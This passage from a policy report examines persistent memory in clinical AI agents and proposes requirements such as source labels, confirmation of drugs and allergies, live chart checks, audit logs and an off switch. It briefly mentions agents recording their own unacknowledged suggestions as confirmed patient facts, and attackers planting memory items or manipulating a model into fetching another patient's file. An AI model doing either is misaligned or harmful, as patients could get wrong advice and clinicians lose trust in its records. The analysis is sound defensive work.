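| Many simulated visits | None specific to memory | Synthetic data, virtual patients and long conversations |
| Planted memory errors | None specific to memory | Hostile prompts and recognition of tool errors |
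| Snapshots for replay | None specific to memory | Availability of audit logs for the underlying model |
| Memory state in incident reports | Reports of serious events, without a field for memory | Apparently none |

The EU will come closer to requiring snapshots when the AI Act's logging duties reach medical devices in August 2028. Makers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the Act does not specifically require a copy of an agent's memory. Six months may also be too short. If an agent stored a false item in March that led it to harm the patient in October, the maker might already have deleted the log of the March conversation.

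## What should a clinical agent with memory be required to do?

The first requirement should be that an agent keeps a separate memory only if there is a good reason to. Source links, expiry dates and a nurse's confirmations all take money or time, and an agent that stores no facts about patients avoids most of that expense and work. At least two hospitals run assistants that work this way, reading the chart again for each question.

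### The case for re-reading the chart

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, has built such an assistant into its Epic record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that 1,028 physicians, nurses and students held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. The most common requests were for a specific piece of information (37%) and a summary (27%).

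For every question, the software gives the model the patient's active allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and vaccinations. Each entry includes the date it was recorded, so the model can identify ones that may be out of date. The software then adds up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, with a limit of 50,000 characters (roughly 8,000 words), and can add the ten most recent documents from Brussels' health network. The clinician sees a list of the documents beside each answer and can open them within the record.

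Griot and colleagues write that the application stores no data beyond the session. But its screen lists earlier conversations, so some of their text must be stored somewhere. The paper describes no store of facts extracted from those conversations, so there is no second list of medicines to correct, poison or leak.

The assistant still makes mistakes. During a one-month pilot, a physician complained that it confused preventive with therapeutic doses of anticoagulants, got the timeline wrong, and did not distinguish a current clot from past treatment. It could make the same mistake with a woman who used to take warfarin. Others reported omissions, at least one of them because the software had not indexed pathology results correctly. Users reported only one invented claim, that a patient was being considered for palliative care. The doctors were in fact considering it, but nobody had written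 it down.

These reports do not show how common errors are. After the pilot, users rated fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies, and the study did not measure patients' health.

Stanford Medicine has better figures for a similar system called ChatEHR, which 1,075 trained users adopted. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, checked 719 summaries from routine use against the records. On average, a summary contained 0.73 statements that the record didn't support and 1.60 that it contradicted, although half had at most one such statement. In an earlier pilot, many errors involved the order of events or numerical values such as test results.

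Re-reading also takes time. Most ChatEHR answers arrived in under 20 seconds, but answers from long records took up to 50, mainly because the software had to assemble the records. A patient on the telephone would find 50 seconds of silence strange. An agent could load the chart before a scheduled call, but not before an incoming one.

The main weakness of re-reading the chart is that the agent repeats any errors in it, such as the "PE" in the history of the man who never had an embolism.

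### The case for curated memory

A curated memory holds selected, up-to-date facts, so the model does not have to work out what is current from years of notes. On LEMMA-Bench, this approach was more accurate than giving the model the whole record. A memory can also hold information missing from the chart, but it can introduce new errors and keep errors that have since been corrected in the chart.

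*MoM* (2026) tested a form of curation in which the memory tracks the source and status of each fact. This reduced outdated answers on three benchmarks, and worked best when each update came with a label identifying the fact it changed. On natural histories without such labels, it did worse than a system that filtered out old material when a question arrived. Its weak points were extracting facts and recognising when two differently worded statements were about the same thing.

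Unlike a remark on the telephone, a prescription resembles a labelled update because it names the patient, the drug and the dose. This suggests that an agent with access to the chart should read medicines, allergies, diagnoses and test results there rather than keep its own working copy. Its memory would be for information the chart lacks, which is how Mukherjee and colleagues describe the memories in Polaris 4. If a patient contradicts the chart, for example by saying she has stopped warfarin, the agent should store this as her statement, with the date, and send it to a clinician.

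This division fits the default that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend, "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence". The division does not work for a consumer app or telehealth company that cannot read the patient's chart, because it has to keep its own list of medicines. That list therefore needs stricter checks.

### Proposed requirements

No regulator appears to have published a list of requirements for agents' memory, but several groups have proposed parts of one. Kasneci and Kasneci want every write to memory to have a type, a permitted scope, a source and a time limit, and to be revocable. Lin and colleagues propose five testable properties: authorised writes, traceable sources, retrieval limited to people entitled to the item, the ability to restore an earlier state, and verified forgetting. The hospital design by Yang and colleagues covers access and logging. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*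 (2026), a chapter for academic medical centres, sets out which actions need a person's approval and how to shut an agent down.

Existing research offers less help with repairing an agent's memory than with adding to it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any way to return to an earlier state, and 66 dealt with forgetting.

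The table combines these proposals with existing rules. Requirements marked "Inference" follow from the evidence on memory errors, but nobody appears to have proposed them in quite this form.

| Requirement | Failure it answers | Test | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, author and date on every item | Nobody can tell a sound fact from an old or misheard one | Trace a random sample of items to the original words | Keeping the links through every rewrite | Proposed by Lin and colleagues |
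| Binding to one patient's identity | A relative's illness or drug becomes the patient's | Simulate calls in which patients discuss relatives | Identity checks, and sorting out unclear statements | Inference |
| Confirmation of high-risk items | A guess or misheard drug becomes a fact | Plant false drugs and allergies and count how many pass | Staff time | Proposed for changes to the chart; inference for memory |
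| Expiry or recheck date | A true fact goes out of date | Change a fact without telling the agent and measure how long the old one lasts | Repeated questions | Proposed by Kasneci and Kasneci |
| Contradictions flagged, earlier versions kept | A wrong update erases a correct fact | Supply conflicting facts and check that both survive | A queue of conflicts to resolve | Law for treatment records in Germany; otherwise a proposal |
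| Separation between patients | One patient's information reaches another | Request other patients' items from an ordinary login | Less sharing of useful examples | Privacy law limits access; separate stores are a proposal |
| Live check before advice or action | The agent acts on an outdated copy | Change the chart just before a call | Access to the record, and delay | Inference, based on a proposal to verify stale items |
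| Display of the items relied on | A reviewer cannot see why the agent gave its advice | Plant errors and count how many reviewers catch | Reading time | FDA guidance for exempt decision support; otherwise a proposal |
| Correction that reaches every copy | A corrected error returns | Correct an item, then search every store and question the agent | Tracking everything derived from an item | Partly law under HIPAA and the GDPR |
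| Deletion | Private or planted content survives removal | Compare with an agent that never had the item | Loss of useful items derived from it | Law in some cases; no general right under HIPAA |
| Audit log | Nobody can reconstruct an incident | Rebuild the memory as it stood on a past date | Another sensitive store to protect | Partly law under HIPAA; EU AI Act duties for devices from August 2028 |
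| A way to run with memory off | A corrupted memory forces a hospital to choose between bad advice and no service | Switch memory off during a drill | A fallback that staff must practise | Proposed by Lin and colleagues for testing; inference for routine care |

The requirements for confirmation and live checks should depend on what the agent can do with a remembered item. An agent that remembers only that a patient prefers morning appointments needs separation, correction and deletion, but hardly needs a nurse to confirm the preference.

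### When the agent writes an item

A source label should record the kind of source as well as where to find it. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a general-purpose assistant that distinguishes between information from the user, the agent, outside sources and the system, and does not let content raise its own level of trust. In a clinic, this rule could stop an agent from treating its own mistake as evidence after the mistake enters a signed note. The sentence would still carry the label "from the agent's memory", so the agent could not count it as independent confirmation. The EHR would have to preserve the label after a clinician signs the note, which most hospital records may not do now.

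A memory item can have a source link and still be wrong. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that the sources attached to a memory can omit relevant evidence, and that well-supported facts can still combine into an unsupported claim. For example, a chart might show that a woman stopped warfarin and that she had a bleed. If the agent stores "stopped warfarin because of a bleed", it has a source for each fact but none for the causal link. A doctor who later reads this might avoid giving her any anticoagulant. The test in the table should therefore compare the whole statement with the original words.

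Binding an item to a patient requires knowing whose file it belongs in and whom it describes. The software should identify the file's owner from the verified caller or the open chart, not from the model's inference. The model can then mark the person described, so "brother takes warfarin" stays in a woman's file as a fact about her brother. If the wording doesn't make clear whom the item describes, the agent should ask.

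Confirmation matters because agents can record their own suggestions as facts. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after conversations in which the user had not acknowledged some of the agent's proposals. When the agents stored these proposals, they recorded 86–100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. If a clinical agent suggested taking a tablet in the evening and the patient changed the subject, the agent might record that she takes it in the evening.

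Assistants create most of their memories without the user asking, and approving them all would be impractical. But the agent should keep a new allergy, drug, dose or diagnosis marked as unconfirmed, and not base advice on it, until a clinician or a reliable record confirms it. The agent should still tell the clinician about an unconfirmed allergy at once, since ignoring a real one could be fatal.

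*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* requires a person to approve every change an agent makes to the medication or problem list in the chart. It also warns that if reviewers almost never reject anything, they may have stopped checking. A hospital can test for this by occasionally planting errors among the items for approval, as long as it removes them before they can affect care.

### While the item is in storage

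A recheck date limits how long an outdated fact can last. If an agent rechecks N items every T months, it has to ask N/T questions a month. A fact that changes at a random moment stays wrong for T/2 months on average, assuming the recheck always catches it. With 12 items and a six-month interval, the agent asks two questions a month, and an outdated fact lasts three months on average. Monthly rechecks would cut that average to half a month but require 12 questions a month. The interval should therefore vary by fact. The agent should recheck medicines before every call that concerns them, but it may never need to recheck a patient's former career.

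Deleting items automatically at the end of the interval would be dangerous. Haghifam and colleagues had a language model classify 7,073 types of remembered information from simulated patients as safe to forget (40%), never to forget (7%) or uncertain (53%). Their system protects the last two groups from deletion. When the date on an allergy expires, the agent should likewise keep the entry and ask about it.

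When new information conflicts with old, the agent should keep both versions, flag the conflict, and mark which version has the better source. Even a good system makes mistakes when it chooses automatically. The one that Haghifam and colleagues built had a wrongful archiving rate of 7.6%, compared with 17.6% for a simple rule. If a system wrongly archives a current anticoagulant, a surgeon may not learn that the patient is taking it. Flagging creates work, though, and an unresolved conflict is not much better than an error. Conflicts about drugs should therefore reach a named person within a set time.

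Keeping patients' information separate should not depend on the model following instructions. Lin and colleagues describe tests with synthetic users in which any one of three measures could block leaks from a shared store: dividing the store by user, filtering items by owner, or checking ownership just before the model receives them. The hospital design by Yang and colleagues controls access through the operating system, as a shared computer does for each user's files. If a model were manipulated into requesting another patient's file, the operating system would block the request. These controls do not stop an agent from recording a drug taken by a patient's brother as one she takes, because that mistake occurs within her own file.

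### When the agent uses the item

Checking the live record is the most direct defence against relying on an outdated copy in the agent's memory. Before the agent tells a patient to continue, stop or change a drug, the software should fetch the current prescriptions and compare them with the agent's planned recommendation. If the two conflict, or the record is unavailable, the agent should pass the question to a clinician.

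This check looks feasible. *EHR-MCP* (2025) tested a language model that queried a hospital's record system for information on infectious diseases. The model was almost perfect on simple retrieval but had trouble with complex tasks, partly because it specified the queries incorrectly. Looking up current anticoagulants is a simple task. The developer can make it safer by writing the query in advance and having the software run it every time, instead of relying on the model to do so.

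The model is also inexpensive to use. ChatEHR's model costs averaged $0.16 per query, so one such check before each of 1,000 monthly calls would cost about $160 a month. Building and maintaining the agent's connection to the record would cost more, especially if patients receive care from several organisations.

When a clinician is the user, the software should show the items it used for each recommendation. The Brussels assistant already lists the documents it consults. An agent with memory should also show each item's original wording and date, and anything that conflicts with that item. The survey *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) describes memory designs that keep a structured log so that experts can trace a recommendation to its evidence.

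### After someone finds an error

When a user corrects a fact, the correction must also reach copies the user cannot see. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) distinguishes visible memory, which users can inspect, from internal memory, which may stay hidden from them. A patient could correct her medication on the visible list while an internal summary still contained the old one. After a correction, the developer should search every memory store for the old fact, then ask the agent questions whose answers would reveal it if it remained.

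Task memory needs the same treatment, since agents can learn new methods from faulty ones. In an experiment described by Lin and colleagues, removing harmful stored skills recovered little of an agent's lost performance. Removing everything the agent had derived from them recovered more, though not all. The safest course is to stop the agent from retrieving derived items until someone has checked them.

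Ding and colleagues point out that a permanent audit log makes complete deletion impossible, and that deleting everything derived from an item requires links back to that item, which summarising often destroys. One compromise is for the log to record that an item existed, when the agent used it and what the agent derived from it, but not its content. Lin and colleagues' definition of a traceable source allows for this. Where the law requires a clinic to keep the original content, the clinic would have to keep it in the official record.

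Backups create a similar problem. Suppose a patient asks the agent in April to forget her pregnancy, and in May the hospital restores a copy from March to remove a planted item. The pregnancy would return. Lin and colleagues therefore require that

restored memory = P(memory at the earlier date)

where P removes everything that people have since deleted and applies today's access rules. Restoring a copy can also make an agent repeat an action. Ding and colleagues describe how software that restarts from an earlier point may send a request again, which in a clinic could mean a second referral. The log of completed actions should therefore stay intact when the hospital restores the memory.

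*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends recording which agent took each action, when, for which patient, what information it accessed, and the result. For an agent with memory, the log should also include each write to memory and each item retrieved from it.

Finally, a hospital needs to be able to switch memory off without losing the whole service. The chapter recommends deciding in advance what will pause an agent automatically, who can pause and restart it, what staff will do in the meantime, and how often to test the switch. During a test, staff might discover that the person who runs the fallback does not work at weekends. If the agent's memory contains the only record of an allergy, switching it off creates a new danger, which is another reason to put such facts in the chart.

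The same switch makes it possible to measure whether memory is worth having. Lin and colleagues propose testing an agent on permitted tasks that depend on memory, with the same tools available in both conditions. If U is its score with memory, U₀ its score without memory, and m the lowest acceptable score, chosen in advance, the agent passes only if

U ≥ m > U₀

A clinical agent should be required to perform better with its memory than without it. Otherwise, a developer could pass the safety tests with a memory that stores almost nothing useful. If an agent does just as well without memory, the hospital has little reason to accept the risks of keeping one.

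### Would these requirements have stopped the warfarin advice?

The answer depends on how "takes warfarin" got into the agent's memory. In the original example, the entry was true until the cardiologist switched the woman to apixaban. In one variation, the agent recorded her brother's warfarin prescription as hers. In another, the agent deleted the entry after she corrected it, then added it again from a signed note it had helped write.

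| Requirement | Out-of-date item | Brother's drug | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, author and date | No, but shows the item's age | Perhaps, if someone reads the original words | Yes, if the chart keeps the label |
| Binding to identity | No | Yes | No |
| Confirmation at writing | No, because it was true then | Probably | Perhaps, but the signed note could mislead the reviewer |
| Recheck with the patient | Yes, if she knows what she takes | Yes, if she knows what she takes | Yes, if she knows what she takes |
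| Contradictions flagged | No, because the agent never heard of the switch | Yes, if apixaban is in memory | Yes, if her correction is still on file |
| Separation between patients | No | No | No |
| Live check | Yes, if it reaches the new prescription | Yes, if it reaches her prescriptions | Yes, if it reads prescriptions and not just notes |

Showing the source would not have helped during the call, because no clinician was there to see it. Correction, deletion and an audit log could have prevented a second mistake but not the first. Switching memory off would have removed the item, but the hospital would have had no reason to do that until something went wrong.

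The live check and the question to the patient are the only two checks that could work in all three cases, and both can fail. Suppose the prescription record misses 10% of switches and patients give the wrong answer 30% of the time. If these failures were independent, 3% of switches would get past both checks (0.10 × 0.30). But the failures may well occur together. A woman who has just left a hospital that does not share records with her clinic may also be unsure which tablets to take. If 60% of patients whose switch was missing from the record gave the wrong answer, 6% of switches would get past both checks. These figures are assumptions, but they show why a developer should test the checks together.

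An agent could therefore meet every requirement and still give the wrong advice. It should not tell a patient to continue or stop an anticoagulant based on memory alone. Saying nothing is also unsafe, because a patient who stops her anticoagulant may have a stroke. If the agent cannot determine what she should take, it should connect her to a pharmacist or clinician during the call.

### Who should carry each duty

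In July 2026, the US National Academy of Medicine published draft conditions for safe care in the age of AI. They cover governance, resources, solutions developed with patients, automated measurement of safety, and incentives that put safety first. The draft does not discuss agent memory, but it offers the useful principle of making accountability clear by identifying who controls each part of the system.

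By that principle, the developer should be responsible for how the agent writes, labels, separates, retrieves, corrects and deletes items. A hospital that buys the agent usually cannot change these functions. The developer should also supply the log and the off switch, and publish test results for the complete product. A developer that rents a model from another company should still be responsible for how that model handles memory.

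The hospital controls access to the chart and how much time its staff have for checking. It should connect the agent to current prescriptions, match patients' identities correctly, limit what the agent can see, and decide who resolves conflicts. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* advises hospitals not to let the vendor alone choose the shutdown conditions. Kasneci and Kasneci want one named owner for the safety of the whole system, which would help when a developer blames an outdated chart and the hospital blames the agent.

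If a hospital buys an agent to save nursing hours and counts time spent confirming allergies and drugs as a loss, its managers will be tempted to cut back on these checks. The contract should include that time in the cost of the service.

A clinician should be responsible for judging an item when the software presents it clearly and shows its source, and the clinician has enough time to check it. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that reviewers also need the expertise and authority to reject what they see. It would be unfair to hold a nurse responsible for a hidden memory, or for one of 200 items that she had to approve in ten minutes. Clinicians should report errors they notice, and the hospital should review random samples of conversations, as Griot and colleagues suggest.

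Some organisations have more than one role. The Brussels hospital built its own assistant and notified the Belgian regulator of it as an in-house medical device, so it has the duties of both a developer and a hospital. A company that offers an agent directly to consumers has no hospital to share the work with, so it should provide the clinical checks itself or stop the agent from giving advice that needs them.

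*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) divides control between the organisation, which sets policy and audits the system, and the user, who decides what the system remembers and forgets. Patients should have that control over personal details, and an easy way to dispute clinical ones. They should not be responsible for finding the agent's mistakes, because some patients would be unable to.
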